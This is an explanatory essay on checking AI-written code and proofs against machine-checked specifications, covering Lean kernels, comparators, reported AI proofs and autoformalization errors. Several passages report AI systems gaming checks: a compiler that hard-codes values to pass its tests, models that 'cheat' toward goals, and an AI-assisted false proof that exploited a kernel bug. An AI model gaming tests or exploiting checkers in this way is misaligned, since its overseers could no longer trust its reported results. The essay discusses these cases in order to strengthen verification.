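# Replacing expert reading with machine-checked specifications: can it keep checking costs flat?

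## What does it mean to check outputs against a specification instead of reading them?

Machine-checked specifications let people check work without reading it. An expert defines a correct result in a form a computer can process, and a program accepts or rejects each result by comparing it with that definition. Programmers do a modest version of this when they run tests. Mathematicians do a stricter version when they state a theorem in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. Interest in the method has grown because AI systems now produce code and proofs faster than the people responsible for them can read.

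*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the engineers' output within a year. The firm measures output in pull requests, which are sets of changes that a programmer proposes for the shared code and that a colleague normally reads before they are merged. By the end of the study in April 2026, the firm had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. It coped mostly by handing review to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Engineers did not reverse merged changes more often than before, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects.

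Reading time also grows with the length and difficulty of each output. A software architect interviewed in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) estimated that manually reviewing an AI-written implementation takes three to four times as long as generating it. Referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest packing of spheres, but could not certify all of it, according to *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express. Errors can be even harder to spot in AI-written proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science in *'Proof by intimidation'* that clumsy writing used to reveal a bad mathematician, but AI's wrong proofs look as convincing as its right ones.

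A *specification* describes precisely what counts as a correct output, in a form a machine can check outputs against. The *checker* is the program that accepts or rejects each output. It can be a test suite, a scoring script, a program verifier, or, in a proof assistant such as Lean, the kernel, which is the small component that decides whether a proof is valid. *Verification* means checking that an output meets the specification, and *validation* means checking that the specification captures what the expert meant.

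A machine can do all of the verification but not the validation, because it has nothing to compare the specification with. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The program could keep one copy of each number, giving 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that occurs twice, giving 1, 3, 4. Both readings are sensible, and only the user knows which one is right.

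### From example tests to proofs

Checks against a specification differ in how much the specification requires of an output and in how many inputs the checker covers, and it is useful to distinguish the two.

An example test checks a program's output for one input. For instance, a sorting program given 3, 1, 2 must return 1, 2, 3. Passing guarantees the right answer only for that input. A property test states a condition that must hold for any input, and a tool then generates thousands of random inputs to look for a violation. This covers cases that nobody thought of, but still only a finite number of them.

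A program contract attaches conditions to a program. The precondition must hold before the program runs, and the postcondition must hold when it finishes. A computer can test these conditions each time the program runs, but this catches a violation only when one occurs. A program verifier, such as the one that comes with the language Dafny, can instead prove in advance that the postcondition will hold for every input that meets the precondition. Full formal proof is the most thorough approach, because the specification covers everything the program is supposed to do and the checker confirms a proof that the program does it on all inputs.

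De Moura (2026) argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that testing provides confidence, whereas proof provides a guarantee. He is the original developer of Lean and hardly neutral, but his main example is a good one. An AI agent rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, at every compression level, for any file under a gigabyte. No test suite could check that many files. But the guarantee covers only what the theorem states, and a "compressor" that left every file unchanged would also meet this round-trip condition.

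### A specification for sorting

Sorting a list is the standard example of how a specification goes wrong. Suppose the expert writes that the output must be in increasing order. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, point to a program that always returns an empty list. An empty list has no items out of order, so the program meets the specification, and a verifier can prove this for every possible input. The specification is *too weak*, meaning that it accepts some wrong outputs. A wrong output that the checker accepts is a *false pass*.

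If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, also requiring the right length would not fix it. *Another classic mis-specification*, a University of Washington teaching slide, shows a program that fills an array of n places with the numbers from 1 to n in order, regardless of what the array held before. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

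Even the clause requiring "the same items" must be written carefully. *Case Study*, a tutorial for F*, a programming language with built-in proofs, requires only that every item in one list also occur in the other. The tutorial calls this version a bit weak because it ignores repeats. Given 3, 1, 3, a program could return 1, 3 and pass. The clause has to count copies, so that the output must be a rearrangement of the input.

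For plain numbers, the specification is now complete. For customer records sorted by surname, the expert may also want people with the same surname to stay in their original order, which takes another clause. If the expert adds that clause without needing it, the specification becomes *too strong* and rejects some correct outputs (each a *false fail*). A specification can be too strong and too weak at once. For the input 3, 1, 3, "strictly increasing order" rejects the correct output 1, 3, 3 and accepts the empty list.

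Beginners are not the only ones who make these mistakes. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay that recommends property tests over example tests, offers a property test for sorting that checks only the order. A function that always returned an empty list would pass it on thousands of random inputs, but would fail the example test printed just above it on the first run. Neither more inputs nor a proof can make up for a missing condition. Amster and colleagues work with 182 pairs of an English requirement and a Dafny contract that do not match, and all 182 contracts pass the verifier. The pairs come from a benchmark whose makers built them that way on purpose, so they don't measure how often such mismatches arise in practice, but they do show that verification alone will not expose them.

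Expert readers miss such gaps too. Lahiri describes an AI-written specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It requires every item in the result to occur in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but it accepts an empty result even when the lists share elements.

### What reading costs and what specifying costs

Let r be the hours an expert needs to read one output properly. Reading N outputs then costs N × r. Specifying costs

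W + V + N × e

where W is the time to write the specification, V the time to validate and repair it, and e the expert time that each output still takes in audits and disputed verdicts. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, describes the same bargain as front-loading: whoever prepares an answer key or a good set of tests makes every later answer quick to check. Specifying becomes cheaper once N exceeds (W + V) / (r − e). If e is as large as r, that never happens.

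With illustrative values of r = 2 hours, W = 60 hours, V = 40 hours and e = 0.1 hours (six minutes), the break-even point is 100 / 1.9, or about 53 outputs. At N = 1,000, reading takes 2,000 hours and specifying takes 60 + 40 + 100 = 200 hours.

Audits and disputes already take up half of those 200 hours. At 10,000 outputs, they take up 1,000 of the 1,100 hours. The break-even point depends mainly on W and V, while the total hours at scale depend mainly on e. Doubling e moves the break-even point only from 53 to 56 outputs, but at N = 1,000 it adds 100 hours, compared with 60 for doubling W.

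Some evidence suggests that AI systems with similar accuracy can need quite different amounts of human checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a measurement of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the cases for one system and 29.6% for the other.

The formula assumes that one specification serves all N outputs. This holds for a thousand attempts at one sorting routine, but a thousand different theorems need a thousand formal statements, so W and V recur with every output. The expert then saves time only if writing and validating a statement takes less time than reading its proof. The formula also counts only hours. It leaves out the harm from false passes, so reducing V appears to save time with no downside.

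### Three meanings of "flat"

The claim that checking costs stay flat runs together three separate claims.

The case that expert time stays flat as outputs get longer is strong, at least in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean. At an assumed 100 lines an hour, reading it would take 170,000 hours, or about 85 working years. A day after the announcement, the non-profit that develops Lean said that it had run the checker on the code and had "full confidence" in the proof. An expert still has to check the formal statement and the definitions behind it, but these do not grow with the proof. The case is weaker for software, because the specification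 can grow with the program. A sorting routine ten times as long needs the same specification, but a payroll system ten times as long probably contains many more rules, and someone has to specify each of them.

Another is that expert time stays flat as the number of outputs grows, which is strictly true only if e is zero. Otherwise, the average expert time per output falls towards e hours, but the total still grows by e hours with each output. In the worked example, that is a twentieth of the rate for reading.

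The remaining claim, that expert time stays flat as the system producing the outputs gets stronger, looks like the hardest to sustain. A weak system asked to sort will mostly make clumsy attempts that leave items out of order. The checker rejects these, so the hole in the specification never matters. A system that searches hard for anything the checker accepts may well find the empty list, since returning it is less work than sorting. Describing his experience with current models, Tao told Live Science that "they will cheat like crazy" to reach a goal they are given. De Moura reports that a C compiler AI agents wrote for Anthropic hard-codes values to pass its test suite, and he argues that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed way of testing.

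A proof covers all inputs, which is why De Moura says it cannot be gamed, but it covers only the conditions that the specification states. The program that returns an empty list, for example, has a valid proof that its output is in order. Because unstated conditions remain unchecked, a stronger producer may require a larger V even when nothing else in the formula changes.

### The hope and the objection

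The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann made a well-known version of the optimistic case in *Prediction* (8 December 2025), forecasting that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. It had previously been too expensive. The operating-system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code as of 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Language models are getting better at writing such proofs, and their fabrications do little harm here because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. People could then ignore AI-written code much as they now ignore the machine code a compiler produces. In a newsletter on the same theme, *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, Kleppmann adds that anyone who carefully reviews AI code by hand saves little time overall.

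Kleppmann grants that the challenge then moves to the specification, but he counts this as progress because writing a specification is far easier than writing the proof by hand. It is easier, but if the machine writes the proof anyway, a specification saves expert time only if writing it takes less time than reading the output.

*The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete formal specification for a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application, a problem it calls "specification inversion". AI can help with the writing, but *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) interprets early evidence as showing that human effort is moving from writing specifications to validating them. In the formula, writing time (W) falls but validation time (V) remains. If AI cut W from 60 hours to 10 in the worked example, V would make up 40 of the remaining 50 hours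 of fixed work.

Some of this disagreement is about N. The inversion argument compares one specification with one application, and at N = 1 it may well be right. It is weaker if AI systems keep rewriting the same application against the same specification, because every rewrite is another output to check. With the illustrative r and e above, W and V together could reach 1,900 hours before reading a thousand such rewrites took less time. But this calculation assumes that the specification stays the same for all thousand. Most software development, as Lahiri points out, consists of changing what existing code does, and each such change requires the expert to return to writing and validating the specification.

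## Why can an expert accept a proof too long to read?

In mathematics a specification can stay fixed for centuries. Fermat's Last Theorem has meant the same thing since about 1637: no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages. According to Anthropic, two months into the review of an earlier version, a reviewer asked about a step that turned out to contain a gap, and Wiles spent a year trying to repair it. In September 2026 the company released a proof of the same theorem, written by Claude in Lean. At 13 million lines, it was too long for any referee to read, but no referee had to read it.

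Mathematicians normally accept a proof they have not read because they trust someone who has. In May 2026 ChatGPT disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recalls that the announcement came with testimonials from mathematicians who had checked the argument, "a few of whom I trusted". This kind of trust depends on somebody being able to get through the argument. For a proof of 13 million lines, a proof assistant does the checking, and people have to vouch only for the statement being proved.

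### From a statement to a verdict

Lean separates a statement from its proof. Anyone can write down a statement without knowing whether it is true. The proof is an object that the kernel can check to see whether it establishes the statement.

Suppose the library holds a proof h of "if P, then Q" and a proof p of P. Applying h to p gives a proof of Q. The kernel accepts this step only if h requires a proof of P and p is one. A long proof consists of many such steps nested together, along with steps that use a few other rules, such as those for unfolding definitions and reasoning by induction. Checking a step requires no judgement or understanding of why the argument works.

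Hardly anyone writes out these steps by hand. Mathematicians and AI models write *tactics*, commands such as "simplify this" or "use induction on n", and a larger and more fallible part of Lean expands them into the full proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, explains that translating everything into a minimal language lets people check the finished proof without trusting the software that helped build it. They also don't need to trust whoever found the proof. In Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's theorem, the AI agents lost track of the project and stopped working together. Leftovers from those attempts make up about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate, but don't make the proof any less valid.

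Every proof eventually rests on axioms, which are statements that the system accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- `Classical.choice`: given any non-empty collection, one may pick an element from it without saying how.
- `Quot.sound`: if one groups objects by a relation, related objects become the same object, much as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction.

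Most mathematicians use all three axioms without comment. But Lean also lets an author add new axioms, including false ones, or write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have proved something, therefore tells them to have Lean print every axiom the theorem depends on. The list should contain nothing beyond those three. If a proof is missing, the list includes `sorryAx`.

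People do skip this step. In April 2025 a reader noticed that some proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, a theorem-proving model, were invalid. In an old version of Lean, a failed search command could insert `sorry` without a warning. Printing the axioms would have exposed the `sorry`, as Niels Voss pointed out in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a forum discussion begun by Rute (2025).

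Knowing that a proof uses only accepted axioms does not tell a reader what the theorem says. *Did you prove it?* warns that it is very easy to write a complicated formula, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove it. An author can also redefine the natural numbers so that what looks like Fermat's Last Theorem means something else. A *comparator* guards against both. Someone trustworthy writes a short "challenge file" containing the statement, with the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof, and the tool checks whether the submitted theorem has exactly that statement.

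The comparator reduces what a person has to read from the whole submission to one short challenge file. Someone still has to read that file because, as Rute notes, it can misstate the problem.

Lean source code can run programs during compilation, and a malicious program can tamper with the result. Careful checkers therefore work on an *export*, a plain listing of the finished proof with no code to run.

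### What a person still has to read

Someone must read the final statement and every definition it depends on, directly or through other definitions, except those from a trusted library. No one needs to read the intermediate theorems or the definitions that appear only inside the proof.

That last exemption holds even when a proof relies on objects far more advanced than those in the theorem. Fermat's theorem mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, but its proof goes through modular forms. Suppose Claude had defined modular forms wrongly. Its lemmas would then be true statements about some other object. If they led by valid steps to aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ, the theorem would still hold. The wrong definition would matter only once somebody used it to state a new theorem. Others may well do that, since Buzzard told Anthropic that such AI-written work is now robust enough to build on.

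An expert checking the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has to read only one line and three axiom names. Producing the proof took dozens of Claude agents 11 days and about six billion tokens of output. They proved 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500, and the result is over five times the size of Mathlib. The only human mathematical input was occasional high-level instructions from the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng, such as which theorem to work on next. Lean checked the finished proof, and a comparator confirmed that its statement matched the one in Mathlib.

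Anthropic reports these checks on its own work, but it also published the proof and shared it with Buzzard, who has led a community project to formalize the theorem since 2024. He confirmed that the proof assumes nothing except the axioms of mathematics. In Xena's *FLT*, on his blog, he says it follows an exposition of Wiles's 1995 argument, not the more modern proof he had been formalizing. So an expert can learn a good deal about a proof of 13 million lines without reading most of it. The case shows that the method can handle a proof this long, but because nobody doubted the theorem, an error in the checker would not have led anyone to believe something false about Fermat's equation.

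### One day for the Riemann Hypothesis

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was a harder test because its conclusion was new. On 20 November 2026 he published a four-page note and a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). There was no ordinary paper. Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge wrote he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. He therefore could not fully vouch for the proof, although he knew it better than any other person.

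The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in a joint statement. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, endorsed it. IT之家 reprinted the statement in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). The statement applies four criteria from a post on Buzzard's blog dated 12 November, eight days before the release, so nobody can have tailored them to the result.

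| Question | What people checked | Who or what did the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | Mathlib's own `RiemannHypothesis` | Experts in Lean and number theory |
| Does the library compile? | A build without errors that reproduces the same export file | Dozens of people |
| Does it prove that statement? | The theorem, against a separate file that imports only Mathlib | Two independent tools, comparator and con-leche's compare mode |
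| Is the proof valid? | The export | Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers |

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks. He compiled all 175,187 files. nanoda, a checker written in Rust, accepted the proof in about 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and con-leche took about 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Another checker, lean4lean, passed every file, though he had to raise a step limit for five of them. He confirmed that the five main theorems use only the three standard axioms. The theorems cover the Riemann Hypothesis and versions of it for Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of the zeta function. They do not cover every function for which mathematicians have made a similar conjecture, as unwire.hk notes in *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

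Sutherland also tested whether the theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. This checks the formal statement more than the proof, because a subtly wrong version would be unlikely to imply those other statements.

The joint statement of 21 November lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report on the Russian site ixbt.com, says that Sutherland's recheck of the full export with that kernel was still running on 22 November. These may be different people's runs. The discrepancy matters little because other checkers had already accepted the full export, but "certified" here refers to a collection of checks by volunteers, not to one official run.

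A day is very quick for the field. According to Understanding AI, a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI had been with other mathematicians for months when Alpöge made his announcement, and they were still working through it afterwards. The draft is far shorter than the 17 million lines, but it is in ordinary mathematical prose, so somebody has to follow it.

The quality of the code didn't slow anyone down either. In a post that Business Standard reported on 26 November in *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge conceded that the Lean "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". He added that his much-quoted figure of 250,000 pages had been a joke. No conventional explanation of the argument existed at that point, although Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had circulated draft notes on its methods. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars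 for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. As far as anyone can tell, the checkers have settled whether the hypothesis is true, but people will take much longer to understand why.

### The work Mathlib had already done

The certifiers could move so fast because a trusted formal statement already existed. Mathlib's version is that every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on. A number theorist can read that in a minute, but all the difficulty is in the definition of ζ.

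The familiar formula for the zeta function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

This sum converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1, and the function has no zeros there. The hypothesis is about the zeros of the function's extension to the rest of the plane. If an author carelessly defined ζ by the sum alone, every point with real part 1 or less would count as a zero, because Lean assigns the value 0 to a sum that doesn't converge. Anyone could then refute the "Riemann Hypothesis" in a few lines. The kernel would accept the refutation because it would be a valid proof about the wrong function.

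Defining the extension properly took expert work. In March 2023 the number theorist David Loeffler announced on a Lean forum, in *Riemann zeta* (Loeffler, 2023), that he had formalized it in about 800 lines. He proved that there is a function ξ, smooth in the strong sense of complex analysis on the whole plane, with

ξ(s) = ½ s(s − 1) π^(−s/2) Γ(s/2) ζ(s)

wherever the sum for ζ(s) converges, and with ξ(1 − s) = ξ(s) everywhere. (Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to complex numbers.)

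Theorems like these also make a definition easier to validate. Only one function is smooth in this sense everywhere except at s = 1 and agrees with the infinite sum to the right of 1. Mathlib has proofs that its ζ has both properties, so a reviewer who reads those two short theorem statements can be sure that ζ is the right function without working through its construction. Joseph Myers similarly argued in Rute's discussion that a definition may need more lemmas showing that it is correct and usable before Mathlib should accept it.

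The scrutiny continued for years. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), a journal paper submitted in March 2025 and published that July, described the wider project, including the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathlib's maintainers also check the library's statements of famous conjectures. By December 2025 Elliot Glazer, another participant in Rute's discussion, thought `RiemannHypothesis` had been "thoroughly scrutinized by now". Alpöge's proof arrived nearly eleven months later, and the certifiers benefited from all of this work with no extra effort.

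Mathlib has taken a lot of work and money. Anthropic's comparison implies that it has at most 2.6 million lines, and volunteers wrote and reviewed much of it. In July 2025 Alex Gerko gave $5 million to set up the Mathlib Initiative and another $5 million to the Lean FRO. It wouldn't make sense to attribute all of that to one theorem. But suppose, for illustration, that writing and reviewing the zeta-function definitions took 2,000 expert hours, about a year's full-time work. That is just over 1% of the 170,000 hours that reading Alpöge's library would take. Spending 2,000 hours on definitions would be absurd for a twenty-page proof about a new object that nobody will use again.

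Most theorems are more like that second case. Timothy Chow, also writing in Rute's discussion, contrasts a claimed proof of a famous conjecture with a claim that Lean has validated some "random" lemma in a preprint. He thinks the lemma is considerably harder to deal with, because an average referee cannot easily tell whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. *Did you prove it?* likewise requires a Lean expert to confirm the match whenever the statement is not already in Mathlib.

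Stating even well-known open problems in Lean often requires definitions that Mathlib lacks. In December 2025, Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind collection of open problems in Lean, had over 4,000 lines of definitions and supporting material waiting to go into Mathlib. Yaël Dillies said that Google DeepMind was more or less paying him to work on this. Experts still add definitions to the library by hand, for proofs that may never come. Using a language model to write the missing statements would save them time, but the models mistranslate often enough that someone has to check the result.

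Another advantage of mathematics, in famous and obscure cases alike, is that a formal proof either passes the check or fails it. There is no equivalent of passing 98% of the tests, so nobody has to decide whether the remaining 2% matters.

### When the checker is wrong

All this assumes that the kernel rejects invalid proofs. A *soundness bug* lets it accept a proof of a contradiction, from which one can derive any statement. Lean had several in the summer of 2026. Other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have also had them, as the Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes.

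The most striking kernel bug came to light through the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`, that exploited a missing check in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within the hour, according to their postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The release notes for the repaired version, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), say that the bug could be exploited even against people who used comparator.

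A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the false disproof. The standard reason to trust such checkers, given by Hindustan Times, is that kernels exist in several programming languages and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. Nanoda did perform the check that Lean's kernel lacked, but an unrelated bug let the proof through. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

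The standard reason, that two checkers accepted the proof, is a good one if errors are accidental. An honest but mistaken proof passes both checkers only if they fail on the same mistake. A proof designed to deceive can exploit a different flaw in each checker, as long as one proof can exploit both. An AI system that keeps trying until the checkers accept could produce a proof that does this without anyone intending it.

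Different checkers sometimes share a fault. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the notes for a release of 21 August, describes a false proof that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted, although the developers believe lean4lean was immune. The earlier Collatz bug did affect lean4lean, because the relevant part of its code is a port of the official kernel. Checkers with different names and programming languages can therefore be less independent than they appear.

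AI is also finding these bugs. Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found the kernel bug fixed on 22 July, according to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), though it did not affect the recommended comparator procedure. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists four of its kernel fixes as fixes for soundness bugs, including those from July, and says that two of these bugs affected comparator users. The 21 August notes add another, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with the company's internal models and reported. An OpenAI agent then wrote two distinct exploits for it, and nanoda caught both.

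It is hard to say whether these bugs should lower or raise confidence in Lean. The kernel was evidently less reliable before July than most users assumed. But people reported the bugs, the developers fixed them, and all the fixes above came out before Alpöge's proof did.

In September, the security firm Trail of Bits reported a problem in Lean that was less serious than it looked. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows Lean apparently accepting a proof of the theorem only a few lines long. Lean lets an author run compiled code and use the answer as evidence, which is faster but requires trusting the compiler. For one low-level operation on text, the compiled code gave a different answer from the logical definition, which is enough to derive a contradiction. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. A developer opened a fix for the memory-safety part about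 90 minutes after the report and merged it within roughly three hours. The remaining mismatch took five days to fix.

The firm says this was not a kernel soundness bug. Anyone who printed the theorem's axioms would have seen a fourth one, which records the reliance on compiled code. But some legitimate proofs also carry that axiom, so someone has to check any proof that has it. The solutions that the company Harmonic released for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad relied on compiled code in this way, and Kim Morrison reviewed each use by hand. She concluded that the uses were fine, "but a bit scary" in Voss's summary.

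Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, give stronger protection against error. According to the joint statement, formal proofs that assume set theory show that neither will ever accept an invalid argument. Some trust is still needed, because a program had to check those proofs and the checkers run on ordinary compilers and hardware. But an invalid proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would have had to get past both of these checkers and several others that have not been proved correct. Understanding AI concludes that the Riemann proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs at once. That seems right about the proof, but the formal statement it proves could misstate the hypothesis even if the checkers had no bugs.

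Rechecking with many programs takes machine time but very little expert time. Kiota, a kernel written from scratch in Rust, checked all of Mathlib in 36.8 minutes (*Checker "kiota"*, Lean Kernel Arena). Anyone can submit a kernel to the Arena. In slides from June, Lean FRO (2026) explained that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. Experts spend their time writing the kernels and investigating those disagreements, and their work benefits every theorem checked afterwards.

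So far, though, this kind of checking has mostly been for specialists. The Lean FRO plans to make it routine in its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027. A new command, `lake check`, will export a project and recheck it with the official kernel or another that the user names. A "paranoid" setting will run every kernel that ships with Lean, including new ones from independent developers, and comparator will come with the standard installation. The Lean FRO also runs Palomar, a registry that rechecks submitted results and publishes each one's exact statement, the libraries it depends on and its reviewers' comments. Readers can then see what was proved before they rely on the check.

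## How often do language models mistranslate mathematics into formal statements?

Publishing a theorem's exact statement helps only readers who can tell whether it is the right one. Mathlib's experts had settled on the right statement of the Riemann Hypothesis before anyone proved it. Most theorems still need someone to write the formal statement, and language models increasingly do this, which is called *autoformalization*. A translation is *faithful* if it means the same as its source. A *misformalization* is a statement that Lean accepts as well formed but that means something different from the source.

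Lean compiles a statement if every name in it is defined and its parts have compatible types. For instance, it would reject the claim that a continuous function is a prime number. A statement can compile without a proof, so it may be false, or true but different from the intended theorem.

### One theorem, three formal statements

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, start from the extreme value theorem: "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." (On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 including both ends.) They give three Lean versions. In words, with K for the set and f for the function, these are:

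- Version A: if K is compact and non-empty and f is continuous on K, then there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
- Version B: if K is compact and f is continuous on K, then there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
- Version C: if K is compact and non-empty and f is continuous on K, then for every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

All three compile, but only A expresses the theorem. B is false because the empty set is compact and any function is continuous on it, but it contains no x to choose. C is trivially true because x may depend on y. One can always choose x = y, and f(y) ≤ f(y) holds for every function, continuous or not.

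B is too strong a specification, so nobody will ever prove it, and after enough failed attempts someone may look at the statement again. C is too weak, and no failed proofs will prompt anyone to recheck it. Its proof takes a line, the kernel accepts it, and the library gains a "theorem" about maxima that has nothing to do with them.

Like B, the English sentence omits "non-empty", because mathematicians take that condition for granted. B is therefore the more literal translation, but a good translator has to supply conditions that the source leaves out.

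Mohammad and Sheikh also measured how often a failed proof reveals an error in the formal statement. They used fixed rules to introduce known errors into correct Lean statements, then ran an automatic proof search on the results. The search failed on 62% of the statements with a hypothesis error, 46% of those with a quantifier error (such as swapping "for every" and "there is"), and 18% of those with a changed type (such as one kind of number in place of another). Across all kinds of error, the search failed on 41%.

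Even 41% is probably generous. The statements came from areas that Mathlib covers, and the search failed on only 3% of the faithful ones. For a hard new theorem, an automatic search would usually fail even on a faithful statement, so a failure would be much weaker evidence of a mistranslation.

### Other ways to get a statement wrong

Leaving out a hypothesis makes a theorem stronger and often false, as in B. Telling whether it is false requires working through the mathematics, and even people who study these errors make mistakes. Mohammad and Sheikh discuss the theorem that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, meaning that if it sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two different elements to the same place. One translation replaced groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses. Mohammad and Sheikh class this as a difference of convention,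 but the monoid version is false. The map from pairs of natural numbers (a, b) to a + b sends only (0, 0) to 0, yet it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited several benchmarks, which are collections of formal statements for testing AI provers. One of their examples is a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the condition that the space be finite-dimensional. They mistakenly say that the theorem needs this condition. It holds in every dimension given the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms.

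Leaving out part of the conclusion has the reverse effect, because the theorem then claims less. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem that requires proving an inequality and finding when its two sides are equal. The Lean version includes only the inequality, so a prover can pass without finding the equality cases.

Changing the type of number can make a false statement provable or a true statement false. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 2 − 3 = 0. If a and b should have been integers but the translator made them natural numbers, then a − b ≥ 0 becomes provable for all a and b, although it is not true for all integers. The equation (a − b) + b = a, which is true for all integers, becomes false whenever a is smaller than b.

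Lean also gives many operations a default value where ordinary mathematics leaves them undefined. Dividing by zero gives zero, and so does taking the real square root of −1. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that is easier to miss, a textbook exercise to prove that a non-empty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. The exercise implicitly assumes that the matrices have inverses. Mathlib, however, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every hypothesis of the Lean version, but it doesn't contain the identity. Three human reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10 for faithfulness.

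Sometimes the hypotheses of a formal statement contradict each other. An early version of one problem in CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark, was meant to make N the smallest period by requiring that no smaller number be a period. But its definition always counted 0 as a period, so no N could qualify. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a prover can prove such a statement without doing any combinatorics.

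A condition that is always true can instead make the larger statement containing it false. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples concerns when a complex function g has a logarithm. The source requires that g have no zeros and that it turn every loop into one that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The Lean version required only that, for each loop, *some* loop can shrink to a point, which is always true. The Lean statement therefore means that every function without zeros has a logarithm, which is false for g(z) = z on a ring around zero.

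Even a typing error can go unnoticed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that, under Lean's default settings, an undeclared symbol can become a new hidden parameter. The file then compiles without an error message, and the mistake surfaces only when someone finds the theorem trivial or impossible to prove.

### What the studies measured

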